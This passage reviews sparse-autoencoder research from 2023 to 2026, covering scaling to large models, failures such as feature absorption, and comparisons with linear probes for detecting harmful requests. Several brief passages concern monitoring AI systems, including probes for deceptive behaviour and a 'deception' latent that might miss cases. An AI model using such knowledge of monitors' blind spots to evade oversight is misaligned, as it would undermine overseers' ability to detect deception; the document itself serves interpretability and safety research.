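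| Claim | Status on 31 December 2023 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models use superposition | Suggested | Toy networks do, and groups of neurons in Pythia models jointly encode phrases. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. |
| Autoencoders find the model's own features | Shown on synthetic data, suggested for language models | Some latents change the output as expected. Feature splitting, mismatched diagnostics and the missing knee count against a single correct list. |
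| The method scales to large models | Untested | Training takes little compute on small models. The estimates for large ones ran as high as the cost of training the model itself. |
| The results beat simpler tools | Suggested against unsupervised methods, untested against linear probes | Latents had higher autointerpretability scores than PCA, ICA and neurons, mainly in early layers. The one comparison with a supervised method, LEACE, had disappeared from the Pythia paper by October. |

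## 2024: larger autoencoders and the first failures

At the end of 2023 nobody had tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on large models. By August 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all tried them, and they worked better than a sceptic would have expected. That year, researchers with far less computing power also found faults in the method that larger autoencoders did not obviously fix.

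### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from Anthropic's one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model the company had released two months earlier. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

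Many of the latents were more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It activates on a misspelled variable in Python, C or Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

The researchers then held these latents at chosen values. When they held the error latent high, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they held it far below zero, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. When they held a latent for addition high and asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. These effects are good evidence that the descriptions of the latents fit, because the researchers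 had based the descriptions only on the text that activates the latents.

Most of these cases were hand-picked, but Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents had clearly higher autointerpretability scores. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. So the method still found nameable directions that affect a large model's output and that looking at individual neurons would not have revealed, though in 2023 it could easily have failed to.

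The results gave less support to the hope of listing every feature. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept usually has its own latent only if its frequency in the text is above roughly one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

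The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents times the amount of data. If the data must grow in proportion to the latents, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, going from 12 million latents to a billion would multiply the compute for a single layer by roughly 83², or nearly 7,000. They thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet itself, and that the field would have to find more efficient algorithms.

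The paper also compares the latents with a supervised method on seven concepts. For each concept, the researchers took the one or two examples they had used to find the latent, subtracted the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones, and tried to steer the model with the resulting direction. This worked about as well as the latent for two concepts and failed for the other five. But the researchers had chosen these concepts because steering with the latent had succeeded, so the comparison could not include a case where the latent failed and the supervised direction worked. A direction computed from one or two examples is also a weak baseline. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that supervised methods might do as well or better with more examples.

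### GPT-4

In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million latents that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. The team replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. Without the L1 penalty, the loss does not directly push activations to shrink. The team also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term to make dead latents active again. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these two measures.

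Anthropic's 2023 claim that the remaining obstacles were a matter of engineering turned out to be largely right for shrinkage and dead latents. Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error fell in a regular way as they added latents, and that the data needed to finish training grew more slowly than the dictionary, as roughly the 0.65th power of its size. At that rate, going from 12 million latents to a billion would take about 1,500 times the compute, compared with 7,000 times if data grew in proportion to the dictionary, though they expected the trend to break down at some point. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

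The most informative number in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures how much of GPT-4's performance is lost when the autoencoder's copy replaces the activations of one layer. The copy recovered 98.2% of the loss by the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The first figure looks better largely because its baseline is a model with the activations set to zero. Greenblatt had asked in 2023 for explanations good enough to match 90% of a model's training, and the 10% figure was the first direct measurement on a comparable scale. Even that figure overstates how much the method explains, since the copy includes latents that nobody can explain.

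Gao and colleagues warned against treating the loss as the goal. An autoencoder with a separate latent for every possible activation vector would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent at a time, but would explain nothing. They therefore added other tests, including one that used 61 labelled tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. These latents predicted the labels better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream, and they improved during training.

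This came close to the comparison that nobody had run in 2023. It had labelled tasks, good dictionaries and a model that people used, but it compared the autoencoders with single coordinates of the residual stream, which are a much weaker baseline than a linear probe that uses all of them. The test showed that autoencoders often find concepts for which people have labels, but it couldn't show that someone who has the labels should use an autoencoder.

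### Gemma Scope

Few people outside the large companies could train such dictionaries. Google DeepMind addressed this in August, when Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. They covered every layer of two public models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and a few layers of the 27B version. Each latent has a learned threshold. Below it the latent is zero, and above it the activation passes through unchanged, which again avoids most of the shrinkage. Cunningham and colleagues had struggled to train autoencoders on MLP layers, and the Gemma autoencoders damaged the model's predictions less there than in the residual stream. (Lieberum and colleagues point out that this is partly because each MLP contributes only a small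 part of the stream.)

Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that had trained GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. A year earlier, a typical experiment took an hour on one graphics card. The researchers described sparse autoencoders as "still an immature technique" and wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure their quality. The project was thus a large effort to find out whether the method is useful, which the researchers did not claim to know. Its main effect on the bet was to let people with less compute run their own tests.

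### Nine of 180 board features

Some failures had already appeared in March. Robert Huben, who had worked on the Pythia paper, used the Othello model to check whether an autoencoder finds features that are known to exist. Linear probes can read from such a model whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's, which gives 192 possible features. Huben counted a feature as found if a detector had an AUROC above 0.9, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The linear probes exceeded that threshold for 180 of the 192 features.

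He then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the same layer. Only nine of the 180 features had a latent that passed, and all nine were for empty squares, which are the easiest case because they depend only on whether anyone has played there. No latent passed for the colour of a piece, which can change many times in a game.

The experiment had weaknesses. Huben had trained the Othello model himself, and 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original model. Commenters suspected that the autoencoder needed far more data, and objected that its encoder and decoder shared one matrix. With separate matrices and an earlier layer, the count rose to 33, still only 18%. A group working with Neel Nanda reported very similar results from the late layers of the original model, so the poor quality of Huben's model was probably not the main cause of the low count.

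The result fits Bushnaq's argument about the model that draws giraffes. Every square is always in one of three states, so 64 of the 192 features are present in every position, and none of them is rare. An autoencoder can lower its loss by learning common patterns of several squares. Huben answered that his autoencoder had about 122 active latents per position, enough to represent all 64 features. But even with enough latents, the loss does not favour learning individual squares over patterns.

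The Othello result is less worrying for people who study language models if nostalgebraist was right, in replying to Bushnaq, that variables which are always present in one narrow task are rare across all text. The result doesn't refute that reply, but it does show that an autoencoder can miss most of a network's simple, linear features that are meaningful to people, while finding other things. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) later drew a more favourable conclusion from an Othello model, that autoencoders separate compositional features better than probes, which mainly detect what is useful for classification. The two findings are compatible, because a dictionary can be informative about a model and still lack the particular features someone is looking for.

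Huben did not give up on the method. His notes on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, written under his LessWrong name, Aizi, begin with the method's success on a production-scale model.

### Errors that do more harm than noise

Also in March, Wes Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024) examined the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reproduce, using public autoencoders for GPT-2 small. For each activation vector, Gurnee measured how far the autoencoder's copy was from the original, then picked a random vector at the same distance from the original. He replaced the original with the copy, then with the random vector, and measured how much each replacement changed the model's predictions.

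If an autoencoder's errors were ordinary noise, its reconstruction should have changed the model's predictions about as much as a random vector equally far from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Neither did errors building up over a long text, since the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect when Gurnee replaced a single token's activations. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

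Gurnee did not know the cause. One plausible reason is that most random directions have little effect on later layers, whereas an autoencoder drops whatever fits its sparse code badly, and some of that affects the model's output. The result would then be less surprising but still a problem, because squared error weights all directions equally.

The finding weakens the scaling results a little, because they mostly concern reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues partly answered this by showing that, at a fixed sparsity, lower reconstruction error reliably went with less damage to GPT-4's predictions. But in October, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reported that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. It also reported that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector. If the autoencoders had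 missed only a long list of rare features, the error would probably not follow such a simple pattern.

### Feature absorption

In September David Chanin and colleagues described a fault that affects even latents with a clear meaning. They studied which letter a token begins with, which is easy to label perfectly. A language model represents this property, and a linear probe can read it from the activations. Autoencoders, including those from Gemma Scope, have latents that seem to mean "begins with S". But such a latent is inactive on some words that begin with S, such as "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

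Training favours this for the same reason it favours a single latent for "the" in physics texts. Suppose the direction for "begins with S" is (1, 0) and that for the word "short" is (0, 1). The word "short" always has both features, so its activation vector is (1, 1). A "short" latent that points halfway between the two directions can reproduce this vector by itself, with a smaller L1 sum than two separate latents would require. The "begins with S" latent can then stay at zero.

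The newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents directly, but training still rewards them for using one active latent in place of two. A probe along the direction (1, 0) gives 1 for "short", as it does for any other word that starts with S.

Absorption is related to the feature splitting that Anthropic had seen in 2023, but it is harder to notice. Researchers can see that the latents produced by splitting are narrow, whereas a general latent still looks general after absorption. Its strongest examples all begin with S, and its description is right about nearly everything that activates it, so only someone with labels would discover the cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity was not enough to eliminate these misses.

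There was a hint of this in 2023, when Anthropic's latent for Arabic script failed to activate on some Arabic text and another latent activated instead. This looked like a minor flaw at the time, but it is a serious one for safety. A researcher who checks that a "deception" latent is inactive in an important case needs to know that a more specific latent hasn't activated in its place.

### A biased classifier and a misuse detector

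The best practical result of the year also came in March. Greenblatt had asked for test cases in which latents help and simpler methods do not trivially succeed, and Sam Marks and colleagues built one. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right only about 62% of the time.

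Marks and colleagues then traced which latents influenced the classifier, read the texts that activated them, and removed the ones that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and then to about 93% after they retrained the classifier without those latents, which roughly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons in the same way helped much less.

An ordinary probe trained on the same data cannot solve this problem, because the labels don't distinguish gender from profession. The result therefore supports the main argument for dictionary learning better than any collection of interesting latents does. However, the researchers knew that the confusion was about gender, and someone who knows that can usually find texts labelled by gender and erase the concept with a method like LEACE. The latents would be most valuable for a confusion that nobody suspects.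 The experiment also covered only one task on a very small model.

In October Anthropic published a test on a task its own safety teams cared about, detecting requests related to the misuse of biology. Classifiers trained on latents beat those trained on raw activations in some settings but not in others. When the two perform equally well on this kind of task, the classifier trained on raw activations is preferable because it doesn't need a dictionary. But a researcher can read which latents a classifier relies on and may notice that it has learned something irrelevant from the training data, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure.

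### When to change the stake

In March 2024, it was too early to cancel plans to fund a few more exploratory projects. The Othello and GPT-2 experiments were small, and both failures may have had causes that better training could fix. Marks and colleagues also published a successful result that month.

The results of May and June were a good reason to think it more likely that the method works on large models, even though features for some London boroughs were missing. They were a weaker reason to train even larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues had no objective measure of quality and thought they might be orders of magnitude short of a complete list of features, and each further step towards one would need far more compute than the last.

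September 2024 was the best time for funders to shift money from scaling sparse autoencoders to testing them. By then, Chanin and colleagues had shown that the sparsity objective causes a fault in the latents, so larger autoencoders were unlikely to fix it. Gemma Scope had also made trained autoencoders available, so researchers could test whether latents were useful without training their own. A funder could have cut spending on larger standard dictionaries and still paid for many more comparisons with probes on labelled tasks. Researchers did not make these comparisons systematically until 2025.

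## 2025: sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes

In early 2025, two studies compared latents, mainly from the Gemma Scope autoencoders, with linear probes. One study covered 113 varied tasks, and the other covered a single task from AI safety. Linear probes performed better in both.

### Why researchers expected latents to help

When labelled examples are plentiful, a linear probe on the full activation vector should outperform a probe on latents, because the latents contain less information than the activations. Latents were expected to help under harder conditions, such as when labelled examples are scarce. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 dimensions, and a linear classifier with that many weights can normally fit any labelling of 1,000 examples perfectly, even a random one. Many directions fit the examples, so training may find one that reflects accidents of the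 sample. A probe on only 16 latents is much less able to overfit in this way, and if the latents represent meaningful concepts, its inputs are also better.

For similar reasons, latents should help when labels are wrong or data is unfamiliar. A latent for grammatical errors gets its meaning from the autoencoder's training, before anyone labels a sentence, so wrong labels can't distort it. A probe that uses only latents about the concept itself should keep working on data that lacks an irrelevant pattern found in the training data, such as a difference in formatting.

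A sparse probe's weakness is that researchers have to pick its 16 latents, possibly from a million, using the same few labels. Suppose 10,000 latents are each active on a random half of all texts. With ten labelled examples, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every label by luck, so about ten would look like perfect detectors. A sparse probe is safer than a dense one only if the meaningful latents stand out from those that match by chance.

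### 113 datasets under difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers. The tasks range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts, took the layer 20 activations at the last token, and trained five standard kinds of classifier on them: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For the autoencoder probes, they computed the latents at the same token and kept the 16 or 128 whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They fitted a logistic regression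 to these latents, much as Gurnee and colleagues had done with neurons in 2023.

They scored each classifier by its AUROC, as Huben had done with the Othello model. For example, if three positive examples score 9, 7 and 4 and three negative ones score 5, 2 and 1, the positive example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who already has the five standard classifiers would gain anything from autoencoder probes. They called their procedure the "quiver of arrows":

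1. Train the five standard classifiers, pick the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
2. Do the same again with the autoencoder probes added to the set.
3. Subtract the first test result from the second.

The procedure uses only information a practitioner would have. It fails if the validation data are unlike the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted data the study compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

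| Condition | What they varied | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples | Adding them slightly lowered the average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No better on average than logistic regression |
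| Shifted data (OOD) | Eight tasks with test texts of a different kind, for example in another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

Under standard conditions the gap was small. Across the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores, logistic regression averaged 0.934 and an autoencoder probe with 128 latents averaged 0.919. The largest difference was 0.068, on a task about whether two sentences are paraphrases. The autoencoder probe scored higher on only one dataset.

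The 128 latents are a lot to read, and probes with fewer latents did worse, which weakens the case for accepting a loss of 0.015 to get a readable classifier. The best probes also came from the least sparse autoencoders, those with the most active latents per token.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose which autoencoders to use partly by their test scores, which favoured the autoencoders. They also offered several autoencoder probes at once, which worked against the autoencoders by raising the chance that one would do well on the validation data by luck and then badly on the test data. But the best autoencoder probe still did worse on average when they compared it directly with the best standard classifier, so these flaws in the selection procedure don't explain the result.

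The researchers repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, except those with shifted data, and again found that the latents had no advantage on average, although they did well on a few tasks. They also tested eight autoencoder designs, released between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the differences were not statistically significant. The engineering progress of 2024 had improved reconstruction much more clearly than probing.

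### Gains that disappeared

A few months earlier, the same project had looked more promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the study's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, say that latents would seem to have an advantage until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so bias against the method is unlikely to explain their results.

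The latents at first seemed to beat the baseline on data with many wrong labels, but the researchers had compared the best test scores for each. When they chose by validation scores instead, they could not reliably predict which would do better on a given dataset, so the earlier wins were probably luck.

Another success came from using every token in a text instead of only the last. Anthropic's 2024 test on biology misuse had taken each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and had done the same with each coordinate of the raw activations as a baseline. This suits latents, which are usually zero and become active when something relevant appears. It suits the coordinates badly, because they have no particular meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns which tokens to attend to:

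score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and q and v are directions learned in training: q sets how much each token counts, and v measures the concept. If three tokens have dot products of 0, 3 and 0 with q, their weights are about 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045. If their dot products with v are 1, 5 and 1, the score is about 4.6, whereas a plain average would be 2.3. So the probe can find one relevant token in a long text, which had been the advantage of the pooled latents.

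Four of the 46 datasets illustrate the range of results. The middle column gives the best score from any autoencoder probe that pools all the tokens.

| Task | Linear probe, last token | Pooled latents | Probe with learned token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| New York places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
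| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with last-token linear probes on 46 datasets. The autoencoder probes did better on one dataset (2.2%) with last-token latents and on nine (19.6%) with pooled latents. The number fell to four (8.7%) once the baselines could use learned token weights and both kinds of probe could use either pooling or the last token. These counts are small, but they show how much a result like Anthropic's can depend on the baseline. Anthropic's dataset may also have been one of the few that suit latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to it.

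The most interesting success was on CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was right more often than a probe with 128 latents, and that probe was right considerably more often than logistic regression.

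The three classifiers were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, even though the higher accuracy on mislabelled ones looks like the robustness to wrong labels that researchers had hoped for. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is 12 points more accurate on that quarter and no better overall must be 4 points less accurate on the rest. The team could also find the mislabelled sentences with logistic regression, by looking only at cases where its prediction was confident and differed from the label.

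One latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 at distinguishing human-written texts from ChatGPT's, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier can exploit this difference without learning anything about writing style. The team also found this flaw using logistic regression, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at what it responded to most.

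Subhash and Josh still thought that latents suited this kind of work best. Finding the flaws was much easier with latents because descriptions of them were already available online. They also doubted that their baseline would have worked if punctuation had been only the second or third most useful clue, since a linear probe combines all its clues in one direction. This is a reasonable argument for keeping autoencoders available, but it concerns the time a researcher saves, which the study didn't measure.

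### A latent that responds only in English

The results on shifted data are the hardest to reconcile with the original argument for latents. One latent detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but 0.64 in French translations. The team had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

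Templeton and colleagues had shown that some latents, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, respond to a concept in many languages, but the "living room" latent does not. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours but did not indicate this limit, so a user would discover it only by testing the latent on French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the sparse probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight latents in a probe by relevance, based on their descriptions, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two tasks and did not help with the third. The losses from the shift were much larger, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents did not generalize to the shifted data.

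The evidence covers only eight tasks, and for three of them the shift was a change of language, so it doesn't show that latents transfer badly in every setting.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a study in which classifiers had to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chat model, a task with an obvious use in AI safety. The correct answer did not depend on whether the model would refuse the request. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

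The team had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test. The OOD examples came from different sources. Some disguised a harmful request in ways absent from the training data, and others were harmless but contained alarming text. The team expected linear probes to do better on data like the training data but thought a probe using only a few latents might do better on the OOD test.

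The linear probe was almost perfect on both. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and over 0.999 on the OOD test, which means that fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request were in the wrong order. This surprised the team almost as much as the weakness of the latents. (A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good alarm, because someone still has to choose a threshold that works on new data.)

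No single latent could match this, or even fit the training data well. Probes with more latents, up to 50, came much closer. With about 20, they fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD test than the linear probe, even though the linear probe could pick up thousands of irrelevant patterns. The team had predicted the opposite for good autoencoders.

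Gemma Scope's training data did not include the chat model's own replies. To test whether this explained the autoencoders' weaker results, Smith and colleagues trained new autoencoders on chat data and continued training the existing ones on it. Both methods helped about equally, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Some of the difference comes from the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. In another experiment, the team trained ordinary linear probes on these reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar data, the Gemma Scope reconstructions lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018. On the OOD test they lowered it by 0.048, so about 49 in 1,000 pairs were in the wrong order instead of one. For the autoencoders with extra training on chat data, the drop was 0.039.

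These probes weren't sparse, so probe sparsity can't explain this loss. The autoencoders had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar requests. That fits Gurnee's 2024 finding that reconstruction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size.

The linear probe scored almost perfectly, so the latents had almost no room to beat it on this task. But the team had decided that latents could also pass by coming close to the baseline while working in a substantially different way. They did not reliably meet this standard on the OOD test, although the best single latent from the retrained autoencoders came close to the baseline in some cases.

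### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now. The team planned to work on other subjects, including comparing related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The change was notable because several of its members had built Gemma Scope, at great expense, less than a year earlier.

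The team thought that sparse autoencoders, in their current form, were unlikely to transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. It argued that such a large investment had made the most sense when a transformation seemed possible. The team still expected to use autoencoders as one tool among others. In the announcement, it did not say that they were useless, that nobody should work on them, or that probes win on every kind of unfamiliar data.

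The team said the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own". It also based its decision on problems such as feature absorption, on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and on negative results for other tasks. One of these results came from *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues cite it as evidence that autoencoders are not competitive for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

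The two probing studies are not independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, and the main experiments in both used Gemma Scope autoencoders at the same layer of the same model family. An unusual weakness in those autoencoders would have affected both. The results on Llama, which used another group's autoencoders, make it less likely that such a weakness explains the findings for the standard, scarce-data, imbalanced and noisy conditions, but nobody in either study repeated the tests on shifted data with a different model.

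The team recommended spending less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out why autoencoders fail at practical tasks. That advice follows fairly directly from the finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that newer designs did little to improve probing. A further reduction in reconstruction error would therefore be a poor sign that autoencoders were becoming more useful.

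### Would a perfect autoencoder have won?

A linear probe gets labels for exactly the concept it has to detect, whereas an autoencoder has to divide up everything in the activations without any. A reader of the DeepMind post argued that this makes the contest unfair. With clean labels for a known concept, a linear probe is close to the best possible tool. Latents contain less information than the activations and are nearly linear functions of them, so a probe on latents can learn little that a probe on the activations can't. (The ReLU or threshold in an autoencoder does allow a few additional functions, but that is a small advantage.)

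The reader added that a model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the labels. If the two agreed on 98% of requests, a perfect latent for the model's concept would get 2% of the labels wrong, and an ordinary probe could do better by fitting the human definition. But predicting the model's behaviour would require the model's own concept. The reader suggested testing instead how well latents and probes predict something the model does later, such as whether it refuses, so that a difference between the human definition and the model's would no longer count against the latents.

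A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh raised the further problem that even a flawless autoencoder may need many latents for a complicated concept. If a concept is the sum of 100 independent features of equal weight, a probe with the correct 16 latents captures 16% of the variance, so its correlation with the concept is only 0.4. A linear probe can combine all 100 features in one direction. The commenter also objected that Kantamneni and colleagues had used one layer for every task, chosen because it suited the baselines. Someone who replied agreed that this favours the probes a little but doubted that it made much difference.

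Smith and colleagues came to share some of these doubts. In hindsight, they were much less sure that even the best possible autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They listed four possible reasons for their result:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
- It may be a simple combination, but the autoencoders learned those concepts badly.
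- The autoencoders may have no latents for some of the relevant concepts.
- The latents may represent irrelevant patterns just as well as relevant ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

Better training might fix badly learned or missing concepts. But if harmful intent isn't one of the model's basic concepts, even a perfect autoencoder would be a poor detector of it. The team guessed that several of these reasons apply at once. The reconstructions lost information that a perfect autoencoder would have kept, which supports at least part of the explanation that concepts were badly learned or missing.

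The latents also contributed to the linear probe's success, because the team used them to help clean its training data. While inspecting an early version of the data, the team noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have relied on question marks and done worse on the OOD test.

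Smith and colleagues thought they could have found these flaws by other means with more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had done so with linear probes. But they admitted that if they had used only probes, they might never have noticed the question marks without reading the data by hand.

These objections matter most for the claim that autoencoders find a model's own features, which neither study tested directly. They matter much less to someone who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples, and that person should train a linear probe.

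### Autoencoders or interpretability in general?

Sam Marks, who had led the 2024 work on the biased biography classifier, disagreed with the DeepMind team about what the team's results imply. He argued that sparse probes might not transfer better than ordinary ones even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he thought, that is a limitation of interpretability as a whole, and replacing autoencoders with another method of finding concepts would not help.

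Nanda answered that the team changed direction because of the accumulated evidence, not one experiment. Team members disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. He would have been content if latents had performed nearly as well as the probe. The large gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoders were poor.

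Marks then distinguished two lessons people can draw when a simple baseline does as well as an autoencoder. One is that the autoencoder's earlier success was less impressive than it seemed, and the other is that fewer tasks need interpretability than people had thought. He considered a linear probe an interpretability method only if someone studies the direction it finds, and an ordinary classifier if they merely use its output. By this standard, the harmful-intent result counts against the need for interpretability in general, whereas the use of linear probes to find flaws in datasets mostly shifts credit from autoencoders to another interpretability method.

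Marks applied the same reasoning to his own work. Other researchers had found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well for removing the gender bias. He accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones. This weakens the best practical result of 2024.

Marks is right that comparing classifiers can't by itself separate these explanations. But two of the measurements count specifically against current autoencoders. Probes on reconstructions did worse than probes on the original activations, and the "living room" latent did not respond to French. A better decomposition could fix both problems even if people's goals for interpretability stayed the same.

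Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, accepted both conclusions. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and thought that autoencoders had achieved too little for the work the field had put into them.

Marks proposed a test he considered fairer, in which a person decides which latents a classifier may use, as his team had done with the biographies. He thought that most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where nobody can collect examples that separate the right concept from the wrong one. One participant asked whether such cases would arise in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead use that effort to create the missing examples.

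## 2025 and 2026: tests against random baselines, and the case for other uses

The probing studies compared tools for detecting known concepts. They did not test whether latents correspond to anything a model has learned, and they provided little evidence about tasks where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. One way to study whether latents reflect learned structure is to train autoencoders on something that has none and see whether the usual measures get worse.

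### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In October 2023 Anthropic had done this with a one-layer transformer whose weights it had shuffled. Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol extended the control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first published the work in January 2025 and later gave it a narrower title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

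- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged from each description whether the tokens marked in a text were the right ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the control scored near chance, so the score detects when activations have no stable relation to the text. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained versions.

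Part of the explanation may be that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an input is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where z₁ and z₂ are usually zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂), which has new directions but the same sparse coefficients. An autoencoder can find those coefficients even though W is untrained. Text has this sparse structure because each token is one of many thousands and most tokens are rare. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with a ReLU makes its input look sparser than it was, but they left open which effect matters more.

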